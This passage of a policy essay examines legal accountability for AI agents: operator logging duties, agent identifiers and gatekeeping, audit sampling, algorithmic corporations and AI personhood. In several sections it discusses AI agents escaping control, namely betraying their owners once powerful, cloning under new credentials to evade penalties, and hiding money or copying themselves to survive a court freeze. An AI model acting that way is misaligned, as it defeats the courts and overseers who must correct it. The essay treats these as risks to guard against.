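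Developers who publish a model's weights don't see what other people's agents do with the model, so they can't record it. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove logging code that came with them. A duty on developers to guarantee records would therefore amount to a ban on open-weight models, which placing the duty on operators would avoid.

Open-weight developers could still lose users indirectly. Chan and colleagues worry that if services demand IDs, people who run their own systems will be locked out or forced to use a company that can supply one. A hobbyist could be legally exempt from the duty and still find that no shop accepts their agent.

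### Who decides which agents get in

An identifier that lets a victim find an agent's operator also lets a website block that operator's agents. One example is Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to include a label in its web requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

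Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. Search Engine Journal reported that Amazon maintained throughout that outside agents must identify themselves and have the platform's consent. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted it on 4 August. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser sent all the requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had argued for this outcome. The judges limited their ruling to the way Perplexity's Comet browser works and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

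Anti-hacking law is therefore unlikely to make an agent like Comet identify itself. A duty to present an identifier would require it to, and Amazon could then use the identifier to block the agent.

Many businesses want to block or restrict AI agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some retailers accept shopping agents and others, including Amazon, block them. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, Delta stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. Publishers have gone further with the bots that collect text for AI companies. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and Time now block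 all AI bots except those on an approved list.

Identification can also help an agent gain access to websites. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites sometimes block agents after mistaking them for programs that copy content. A verified identity would help a bank or shop tell an honest customer's agent from such a program. It wouldn't help an agent gain access to the site of a business that wants no agents, or only its own.

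Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, has built a system for identifying AI agents. An agent signs each web request using a method called Web Bot Auth, and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced a category of "signed agents", beginning with ChatGPT agent and three others. Cloudflare's own browser service is in this category, so the company both classifies agents and competes with some of them.

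Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare can now keep a bot out of most of the web, which no single company could do before. Cloudflare alone maintains its list of unwanted AI bots, and the article describes a hypothetical case in which a newcomer that competes with one of Cloudflare's partners ends up on it. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that signed requests are the right long-term solution but argues that Cloudflare built its version mainly for bots, and that "signed agents" looks like a label added to it later. Nemethi also objects to making Cloudflare the arbiter.

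Cloudflare has since proposed letting anyone publish a registry, a list of the web addresses where agents' keys can be found. Websites would choose which registries to trust. The company says the method does not identify individual users. The proposal answers much of the objection in principle, but website owners may all choose the same few registries. Similarly, anyone can set up a certificate authority, but its certificates are of little use unless Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla accept them in their browsers.

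A legislature can avoid strengthening gatekeepers by requiring operators to keep records and be traceable after a harm, without requiring their agents to present an identifier at every website. Victims would then sometimes take longer to find the operator. If the legislature requires agents to identify themselves, it should let several issuers compete and give operators a right to appeal when an issuer refuses them. It would also have to decide whether a shop may refuse an agent simply because it is an agent. That is a question of competition and consumer law, which an identity scheme cannot settle.

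### Logs that nobody reads

A company can keep a perfect log and learn nothing from it, yet customers and regulators may mistake the log's existence for evidence that someone has checked the agent's conduct.

Chan, Wei and colleagues describe how the company TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites, often without checking the privacy policies it was certifying. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. This is probably because untrustworthy websites had the most to gain from a seal that was easy to get.

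Nobody seems to have studied yet whether audit duties change what AI operators do, but economists have tested audits in other fields. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken told randomly chosen villages that the government would certainly audit their road projects, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. The share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

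Roads and factories are not software, but both experiments suggest that audits work when someone independent really carries them out. The version of the duty set out earlier requires operators to keep records and produce them on request, and says nothing about anyone reading them. A legislature could add random checks, which need not be large. If a fraction f of an operator's actions break a rule, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one violation is

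1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an agency's agents drop the spending limit in one booking out of a thousand, a sample of 3,000 bookings has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The auditor should choose the sample after the operator has deposited its daily hash, so that the operator can't alter the chosen entries first. A program could then do most of the reading, as long as a machine can check the rules.

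Sampling will almost never find an isolated harmful act. If one action in ten million leaks a customer's file, a sample of 3,000 actions has a 0.03% chance of including it. Such cases will usually come to light only when a victim complains, so the complaint has to reach someone who will search the log. Even a thoroughly reviewed log shows at most that agents followed the written rules, so reviewing logs should not replace testing agents before release.

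### Objections to any duty, and to particular designs

Most of these objections are much stronger against some designs than others. For each objection, the table separates the problems a legislature could avoid through its choice of design from those it would have to accept.

| Objection | Counts mainly against | Remains under any recording duty |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One identifier shown to every service | The operator holds a record of what users wanted |
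| Erasure | Personal data in a log that others copy permanently | Data must stay until the retention period ends |
| Security | A central store of full logs | More sensitive data to steal, for longer |
| Cost | Full inputs for every action, duties on open-weight developers | Fixed costs that weigh most on small firms |
| Control | One issuer, or a duty to present an identifier everywhere | Somebody decides which operators comply |
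| False assurance | Records without independent checks | Rare violations that nobody reports |

The remedies can conflict. Separate identifiers protect users but make it harder for services to recognise a dangerous agent. Letting many issuers compete limits the power of each, but operators with something to hide will look for the least careful one, as untrustworthy websites apparently did with privacy seals. Keeping logs with the operators protects against a single large theft, but the operators may want to destroy the evidence.

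Privacy is the strongest objection, because even records of harmless actions can expose people's private lives, and better records reveal more. This gives legislatures good reason to require records of fewer actions. Payments and changes to other people's systems can cause direct loss, and a short record of them reveals relatively little. A duty to keep the full text of everything people ask their agents would need a much stronger justification.

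## Holding the AI system itself answerable

If the duty on operators works, every act by an AI agent can be traced to a person or company that can pay for any harm. The law could stop there, or it could also give the agent a lasting record and something of its own to lose, so that it has a reason to behave well when nobody is watching. Research on people who change their names online helps show what this would add.

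### The price of a free new name

Suppose an agent can gain 1 now by cheating a customer. If others recognise it afterwards, they trust it less, which costs it 0.2 in every later round. The agent values each round at 0.9 times the one before, perhaps because it has a 10% chance of shutting down after each round. Cheating then costs it

0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

This loss is larger than the gain, so the agent is better off not cheating. But if the agent can return under a new name for free, nobody connects it with the fraud, so it loses nothing and keeps the whole gain.

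A lasting name deters an agent from cheating only if future payoffs carry enough weight. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the sum in brackets is 4 and the penalty for cheating is 0.8, so the agent still gains by cheating even under a permanent name.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a game in which many players meet in random pairs each round. Each player in a pair gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players can look up an identifier's full history, but not who is behind it.

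If nobody can change identifiers, a mild rule deters cheating. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the last round. A cheater gains 1 but loses 2 in the next round if still present, so cheating brings no net gain on average as long as no more than half the players leave each round.

This rule fails when identifiers are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick describe a more robust convention, which they call "paying your dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have built a record. This gives players a reason to keep an identifier with a good history. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait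 for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once.

In a large population where mistakes are rare, this convention gives players an average payoff per round of

1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour does noticeably better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free, and it harms honest newcomers. The loss in average payoff grows with turnover, from 0.5% when 1% of players leave each round to 14% when a quarter do. Turnover among AI agents can be very high, since many exist for only one task.

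An entry fee for each new name would also deter cheats. In the illustration above, an agent that would have to pay the fee in the round after cheating will stay honest if the fee is more than about 1.11. But a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each setting, such as a group of related support forums, and a cryptographic technique prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without an entry fee or public use of real names.

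The intermediary has to recognise anyone who applies twice, which it can do because each applicant signs the request with a key tied to their real identity. An AI agent has no equivalent of a birth certificate, and its operator can make a copy that applies as a new agent. The remedy is therefore easiest to apply to AI agents if the intermediary issues one identifier to each operator, and the operator's reputation suffers when any of its agents cheats. A lasting name for each agent would then help others see which of the operator's agents to avoid, but the remedy would mainly deter the operator.

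### Why deterring people might not be enough

Arbel and colleagues think that deterring people will often fail because people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. In their example, a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Liability might encourage the company to screen and supervise its staff, but managers can't read employees' minds or follow them everywhere. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murders simply by not committing them.

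Arbel and colleagues expect similar problems with AI agents because an agent's goals come from a mix of its training data, the rewards it received in training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and nobody fully controls that mix. Rewards can also teach the wrong lesson. They compare the model to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. A user could check every step an agent takes, but this would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

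The next step in the argument is that agents respond to incentives. If a tool is unavailable, an agent looks for another, and if a computer is too slow, it moves the work elsewhere. It would likewise count a likely fine as a cost. The fine also has to fall on something that lasts and shares the goals behind the act, so Arbel and colleagues want thick identity as well as thin.

The comparison with Wal-Mart is weaker than it looks because an employer can dismiss an employee but can't change the employee's character. An operator can edit an agent's instructions and narrow its permissions, and a developer can retrain the model. People also don't need to foresee a particular harm to have a reason to prevent it. If operators had to pay for all the harm their agents cause, even when they weren't careless, they would look for safer models and stop using agents for work where the expected damage exceeded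 the benefit. The argument for holding the AI system itself answerable is much stronger when nobody can find the people responsible or make them pay.

The evidence that legal penalties would deter agents is also thin. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal payoffs change, and they invite sceptics to try it. The simulation shows that models can respond to a penalty in a simulated choice, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a long task. That agent would have to consider the law unprompted, estimate its chance of being caught, and give weight to losing money months later. The simulation also comes from the people making the proposal.

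### The algorithmic corporation

The proposed target for penalties is the algorithmic corporation, a company that humans would own but AI agents would run. In law, it would be like any other company, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner of an algorithmic corporation would start by giving one AI manager a master key. The manager could then issue limited permissions to sub-agents, letting one inspect network settings, for example, and another spend up to $100. An act would legally count as the corporation's if, and only if, it carried a valid digital certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an algorithmic corporation could not blame a sub-agent, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

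If the corporation caused harm, a court could order it to pay and could seize its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the agents that manage it, because agents need resources whatever their goals are and cannot run without computing power. The same need should make managers careful about sharing control. In one of their examples, a Claude agent trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul holds the master key, and another that prefers Copenhagen asks for a management role. The first agent might let the second compare taxi fares to the airport, but would be foolish to let it buy the ticket.

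Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. When they do, Arbel and colleagues predict, rival agents would race to spend the corporation's money on their own goals until none was left. Over time, the surviving corporations would be those that pursued a coherent set of goals, so outsiders would not have to work out which agents belonged together.

This could work for agents with long-term plans. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job by Friday has little reason to protect the corporation's assets after Friday, so its discount factor in the earlier game is close to zero. Another difficulty is that the owner could withdraw the profits as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners have no natural wish to fund an agent's private goals, but suggest that some would let a successful AI manager spend part of the money as it likes, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement,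 confiscation might hurt only the owner.

Competition would also favour profitable behaviour, whether or not it was lawful. A corporation with perfectly coherent goals could prosper by cheating customers who never found out. The penalties still depend on records that let a victim prove what happened.

The registry described earlier would let others check the certificates. Arbel and colleagues think existing state company registries could do this, although they see advantages in a federal one. They point to Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise companies governed by software rules, as a sign that the legal change would be modest. Limited liability would encourage owners to register until registration became compulsory. Even then, people who shop for themselves would face no new checks.

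### Anthropomorphism, betrayal and oligarchy

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections to giving AI agents this role. One is that the proposal treats software as if it had human feelings. They reply that a fine only has to change what an agent does and need not frighten or hurt it. This is a good answer, but it makes the proposal depend on the prediction that fines will change agents' behaviour, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

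The second objection is that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and that a corporation would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues respond that agents would seek resources anyway, and that wealth in a registered company is easier to see and confiscate. They also argue that giving agents a lawful way to pursue their goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other corporations that benefit from trade would have a reason to resist a rogue agent. This may help with agents that the courts can still control, but it is much less reassuring about one that has become too powerful for them, which is the case that worries people most. Many of the other corporations might also run on the same model as the rogue agent and share its faults.

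The third objection is that AI-run companies could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax these companies and share out the proceeds, and voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit their size until they had a good record. These remedies would require governments to stand up to some of the richest companies in the country.

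### Arresting a ship

Courts have long acted directly against ships, which can do great damage far from their owners. Under maritime law, a claimant can ask a court to arrest a ship. If the owner doesn't appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship sold and pay the claimant from the proceeds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, uses this as a precedent for AI agents.

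Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms someone. A rule that every agent must have a responsible human would not help the victim, because there is no longer anyone to sue. Other owners might hide behind shell companies. The researchers expect such cases to become common and suggest that a court should be able to seize the agent's money or its registered title, meaning its right to operate in the economy.

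Under Roman law, a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the fund. Leibo and colleagues borrow this idea and propose that AI agents carry a similar fund, or insurance, to cover the damage they might do.

The arrest of ships is a good precedent for compensation, because a ship is worth a lot and the claimant gets paid from its value even if the owner never appears. It is a poor precedent for deterring AI agents, because arrest usually works by putting pressure on people, not by changing how the ship behaves. The owner loses money while the ship is held in port, so the owner or the owner's insurer normally provides a guarantee so that the court will release it. In England, the House of Lords went further in 1997, holding that a claim against a ship is in reality a claim against its owners.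 American law has been more willing to treat the ship itself as the wrongdoer.

Unlike a ship, software can also be in two places at once, so if a court "arrests" an agent's software, a copy can carry on elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem, and compare an agent that clones itself under new credentials to a "phoenix company", which a firm's owners set up to escape the old firm's debts. They suggest requiring a financial stake for each identity, recording which agent created which, and perhaps keeping any new agents of a penalised operator on probation. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, these measures amount to making new names expensive or distrusting newcomers. Probation depends on knowing who the operator is, so it would not work for an agent whose owner nobody can find.

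Arbel and colleagues discuss a similar risk, that agents might set up a new corporation for every instance. They expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this. The cost would have to match the damage at stake, since a $500 fee would do little to deter an agent that can steal $50,000. A large deposit would be a better deterrent if honest corporations got it back and dishonest ones lost it, but it could keep small businesses out.

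### Hiding behind an empty company

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Critics objected that this would shield the robots' makers and operators from liability. A business could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with hardly any money, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue the robot.

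Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. The Council borrowed heavily to buy tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money and the price collapsed. It was a separate legal person, so its creditors had claims against an organisation that could not pay. They sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the governments were not liable for the Council's debts.

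Courts sometimes ignore a company's separate existence and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that, like lightning, it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Robert Thompson's 1991 survey of about 1,600 American cases found that courts did it in roughly 40% of them, so it is not rare once a case reaches court. But the lawsuit would be expensive and its outcome doubtful, so someone who had lost $850 on a plane ticket would not bother to sue.

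A cap on liability weakens the incentive to be careful even when every harm is traceable. In the earlier example, software for $8,000 a year reduced the chance of a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%, preventing $20,000 of expected damage. Suppose the travel agency now runs its booking agents through an algorithmic corporation that holds $100,000. The most a court can take is $100,000, so the software saves the corporation and its owner only

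(3% − 1%) × $100,000 = $2,000

Neither the owner nor a rational AI manager would buy the software, because it would pay for itself only if the corporation had assets of at least $400,000. The cap therefore weakens the incentive for the agent as much as for the human, and a legislature would have to require enough capital or insurance to cover the harm an agent could plausibly do.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability but don't insist on it. Owners would usually lose no more than they had invested, but they could owe more if they left the corporation short of money, mixed its funds with their own, or used it for fraud. Someone who ordered a harmful act, or built a dangerous system carelessly, could not use the corporation to avoid liability. They want courts to pierce the corporate veil readily, and would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed it was necessary.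 These measures would remove most of the owners' protection, and with it the main reason to use such a corporation if they have a choice.

Others want to keep all the liability on people and their companies. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the most advanced AI models as products and would normally treat their developers as the manufacturers. It would deny AI models legal personhood and prevent companies from defending themselves by claiming that their model had "acted on its own". It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability onto other businesses.

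Several states have acted against AI personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes a 2022 Idaho law under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and a 2024 Utah law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced similar bills since 2022. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that one reason for such bills is the fear that companies would use AI personhood to evade responsibility.

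Fewer laws against AI personhood are in force than some reports suggest. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota among the states that have ruled out AI personhood, but Liebman explains that the legislature there removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

It is uncertain whether such laws would stop an algorithmic corporation. The legal person would be the company, not the AI system that manages it, and Liebman notes that the Idaho and Utah laws do not affect corporate personhood. Liebman also cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI systems operate.

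A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting victims claim against an algorithmic corporation's assets while still holding its owners and the model's developer liable for whatever those assets don't cover. The corporation would then be an extra source of compensation, and the people behind it would gain nothing by leaving it without assets. The objection that the corporation would shield these people is strongest when its liability replaces theirs.

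### One model behind a million companies

Even a well-funded corporation may be the wrong target if the fault is in the model's weights. Suppose a million algorithmic corporations run on the same model, and a flaw in its training gives each a one in a thousand chance per year of causing $10,000 of damage. Together they would cause about a thousand accidents a year, costing $10 million. Courts could take $10,000 from each corporation that caused damage, but the others would still be running on the same flawed weights.

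The average corporation would expect to lose $10 a year because of the flaw. If retraining the model cost $2 million, no owner would pay for it to save $10, and customers of a commercial model couldn't retrain it anyway. The developer could retrain it, and would have a clear reason to if it had to pay the $10 million.

Penalties on the corporations might still put market pressure on the developer. If owners knew about the flaw, each would pay up to $10 a year more for a model without it, and a developer that fixed the flaw could earn up to $10 million a year. But an owner who had seen one accident or none could not tell that the model was at fault. Someone would have to compare accidents across many corporations, which is possible only if their records include the model version.

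Penalties could also work without changing the weights. One model can behave differently in different circumstances, so an AI manager that learns of a large fine might become more careful, and a warning in its memory could keep it careful in later sessions. AI managers at other corporations might also become more careful if they learned of the fine. Fines would then deter AI managers much as news of a speed trap deters drivers from speeding. This depends on the manager reading the warning and taking it into account, so it would fail if the model's flaw from training was a tendency to ignore such warnings.

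Arbel and colleagues go further and suggest training AI systems as parts of algorithmic corporations, with rewards that match the legal consequences the systems will face later. A fine could then help shape a system's weights, but only because a developer chose to use it in training. A court that wanted this would have to pressure the developer.

Leibo and colleagues propose that the companies behind the main models check an agent's credentials against a list of penalised agents before serving it. A listed agent would lose access to the best models everywhere at once, which is a heavier penalty than losing one account, but it could still switch to an open-weight model on a private machine. The check would also not address a fault in the weights, since the developer would keep serving the same model to everyone else.

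Whether a penalty on a corporation addresses the cause of the harm therefore depends on where the fault was. If the corporation's own memory or instructions led it to cheat, closing it down removes them, unless someone has kept a copy. If the owner wrote the instructions, the owner can write them again for the next corporation, so the penalty has to reach the owner too.

If an agent has no living owner and rents its own servers, a court may only be able to freeze its account. Once the agent can't pay for computing power, it stops, unless it has hidden money or copied itself to a machine that someone else pays for. Freezing the account would work even if the agent had no stable goals and never responded to threats. The freeze requires only a lasting link between the agent and its money, and a bank or server company that obeys the court.

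## Leaving moral status open

A court that freezes an agent's account treats the agent as a distinct thing with its own money and past. Supporters of identity and record requirements can reply to anyone uneasy about this that the requirements exist to protect people, and that a legislature can adopt them without deciding whether AI systems have moral status. This reply is mostly right, but it fails for some versions of the requirements.

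### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

An AI system is identifiable if others can pick it out and find it again. It has legal duties if the law requires something of the system itself and not only of its operator. It has legal personality if it can hold rights or duties in law, which usually includes owning property, making contracts and appearing in court. It has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that someone could wrong the system and not just its owner.

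| | Lasting identifier | Legal duties | Legal personality | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered drone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cow on an EU farm | Yes, on its ear tags | No | No | Most people think so, to some degree |
| Newborn child | Yes, once the parents register the birth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone thinks so |
| AI agent under the duty on operators | Yes | No | No | Left open |

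EU farmers have to tag their cattle and report the animals' movements so that inspectors can trace diseased meat. Legislators could require this without deciding how much cattle matter morally. Even where the law forbids cruelty to animals, they remain legal objects rather than legal persons (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025).

Duties and personality are harder to separate, because anything with a legal duty has some legal personality in the broad sense. But a legislature could give AI agents only duties, and some legal scholars have proposed this.

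From 1812, Britain's colonies began keeping registers of enslaved people, mainly to detect illegal imports after Britain had banned the slave trade. Each person received a lasting entry, but registration did not free them. Slave societies also punished enslaved people for crimes while treating them as property. Alexander and colleagues use slavery as evidence that a legal category halfway between person and object cannot last. Enslaved people had full moral status even though the law denied them nearly every right, so a legal classification is poor evidence of what someone or something deserves.

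### A company and a river

Alexander and colleagues divide legal persons into two kinds. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, because they are useful, and it can take their rights away. It recognises natural persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are. In their example, a court can dissolve a grandfather's art supply business but not the grandfather. American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, and some have a right to religious freedom, yet nobody considers it killing when a judge dissolves one.

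The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a less straightforward example. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) reports that the law settling Māori claims to the river was the first in the world to declare a river a legal person. Under that law, the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (Parliament of New Zealand, 2017), the river and its tributaries form part of Te Awa Tupua, which has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Two people exercise these on its behalf, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. They are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their powers.

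Nothing in the Act implies that the river can feel. But the Act describes Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" and lists its "intrinsic values", one of which is that the tribes have a responsibility to the river and its well-being. Leibo and colleagues explain that the local Māori regard the river as an ancestor that has shaped who they are and to whom they owe care in return. This comes close to saying that the river matters for its own sake.

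Alexander and colleagues would reply that the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. This fits how the two representatives work but not the wording of the Act, which makes the river itself part of the legal person. When the law passed, Attorney-General Chris Finlayson said the river would have "its own legal identity", as *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017) reported. Alexander and colleagues reserve the term "legal identity" for natural persons.

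The company is therefore better evidence that the law can grant legal personality without asserting moral status. The river supports only the narrower point that a legislature can create a legal person without anyone having to claim that it is conscious.

### The resolution on robots

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that raised the idea of "electronic persons", covered an identity scheme, a recording duty and legal personality. It called for an EU register of advanced robots in categories that needed one, and proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" to record every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. It listed electronic personhood last among six options for the European Commission to study, and only for the most sophisticated robots "in the long run".

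The register and the black box did not depend on electronic personhood. The European Parliament stated that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Another of the six options would have given each robot a registration number linked to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could have looked up who had paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. This would have combined a lasting identity with money for victims, without creating a new legal person. The annex, which sets out what the Parliament wanted the Commission to propose, includes compulsory insurance and the register "for the purposes of traceability", but not electronic persons.

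The public reaction nevertheless focused on electronic persons. In March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create them. Her appeal for signatures in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018) quotes the option on electronic persons but doesn't mention the register or the black box. By mid-April, more than 150 experts had signed, and Euronews (2018) quoted the letter's claim that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Alexander and colleagues put the number of signatories at 285.

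The signatories argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model for robots. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they warned that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. They also rejected the company as a model, because human beings direct a company.

The Parliament had wanted a way to pay victims when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault. The signatories responded partly by arguing about what robots are, for example that they lack free will and self-awareness. People can evidently read a legal change with a practical purpose as a claim about what robots are, especially when it uses the word "person".

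The EU later adopted logging and registration without creating a legal status of electronic persons. In October 2020, the Parliament itself recommended that any new liability rules begin by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### Silence, pragmatism and denial

The simplest way to leave moral status open is to say nothing about it and place every duty on people and companies. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by advisers to the European Commission, does this. The group recommended that producers build logging into their technology where it is proportionate. If the log is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, a court should presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove, unless the defendant can show otherwise.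 An operator that has to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from the producer that omitted the logging.

The same group concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations can be held responsible for the harm these systems cause. Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies* notes a practical difficulty: a system with its own liability would also need its own funds. Neither conclusion required the group to discuss whether such a system might matter morally.

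Other proposals give AI systems a legal role of their own and defend it on practical grounds. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a person and society owe each other. They take the idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities can divide ownership into parts, so that one person can farm a field that only someone else is entitled to sell. A legislature could likewise make an AI agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote.

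The bundle has to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify the agent, communicate with it and make it face consequences. People have bodies and identity papers for this purpose, and companies have registered offices. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could have an entry with a trusted authority or a cryptographic address. On their account, any obligations the agent had would attach to a persistent identity, whether or not the agent had inner experience.

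This proposal is less neutral than it sounds, because Leibo and colleagues hold that there is no fact to discover about whether an AI system is really a person. In their view, communities confer personhood when they find it useful. Anyone who thinks that a being capable of suffering has a claim on others, whatever the community decides, has to reject that view. They could still accept a particular penalty or register that Leibo and colleagues recommend, because its usefulness doesn't depend on that view.

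Arbel and colleagues describe their reasons for acting on AI agents directly as "purely pragmatic" and independent of consciousness. They add that if AI systems were conscious, that would be a separate reason to treat them as legal persons. A reader can therefore accept their case for incentives while holding any view about AI consciousness.

Alexander and colleagues think that splitting the bundle leads to confusion. If the law chooses an entity's rights for convenience, they argue, it has created a fictional person, which is an arrangement among people and cannot be identical to the AI system. If the rights follow from what the system is, the law is recognising a natural person and isn't free to choose among them. They tentatively favour recognising some future AI systems as natural persons and continuing to treat current systems as objects.

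Their own argument for recognising AI systems as natural persons rests on the coherence of the law, not on moral status. They expect people to want to marry robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which anyone can do with an object. But officials would have to decide which AI systems qualify, and the criteria that Alexander and colleagues discuss include sentience and moral agency, so moral status would still matter to that decision.

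The Idaho and Utah laws against AI personhood do the opposite. Idaho's denies personhood to artificial intelligence along with environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's, which Alexander and colleagues mention as a recent example, also names bodies of water, plants and the weather. Utah's legislature would have to change that law before it could grant a river legal personhood, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui.

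The lists in these laws suggest that denying legal personhood is not a judgment about moral status. Utah denies personhood to animals but also punishes cruelty to them, so its legislature evidently thinks that something can matter without being a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further and declared that AI systems are not sentient. That declaration does take a position on a fact that moral status may depend on, but a legislature cannot make it true by voting for it.

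Neither Idaho's law nor Utah's would prevent the state from imposing the duty on operators. The agent would have an identifier and a log, but all the obligations would fall on others.

### The neutrality argument

The claim that a legislature can adopt this duty without deciding whether AI systems have moral status has four premises:

1. The duty falls on operators, which are businesses or public bodies.
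2. The reason for it is to protect and compensate people.
3. That reason is equally good whether or not AI systems have moral status.
4. A legislature can adopt a measure without answering a question that makes no difference to the case for it.

The premise about operators is true of the duty under discussion, though it would be false of a law that penalized the agents themselves. The next two premises also seem right. The user with the $1,100 ticket has the same need for evidence whether or not the agency's agent has moral status, and so does someone whose data an agent has stolen.

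The premises show only that the reasons *for* the duty don't depend on moral status, but a legislature also has to consider the reasons against it. If AI systems matter morally and the duty could harm them, that harm is a reason against it, and a legislature that ignores the harm is in effect assuming that it doesn't count.

Suppose that the duty brings people a net benefit B, that it would do AI systems a harm h if they have moral status, and that the probability of this is p. If someone could measure both on one scale, the duty would be worth adopting when

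B > p × h

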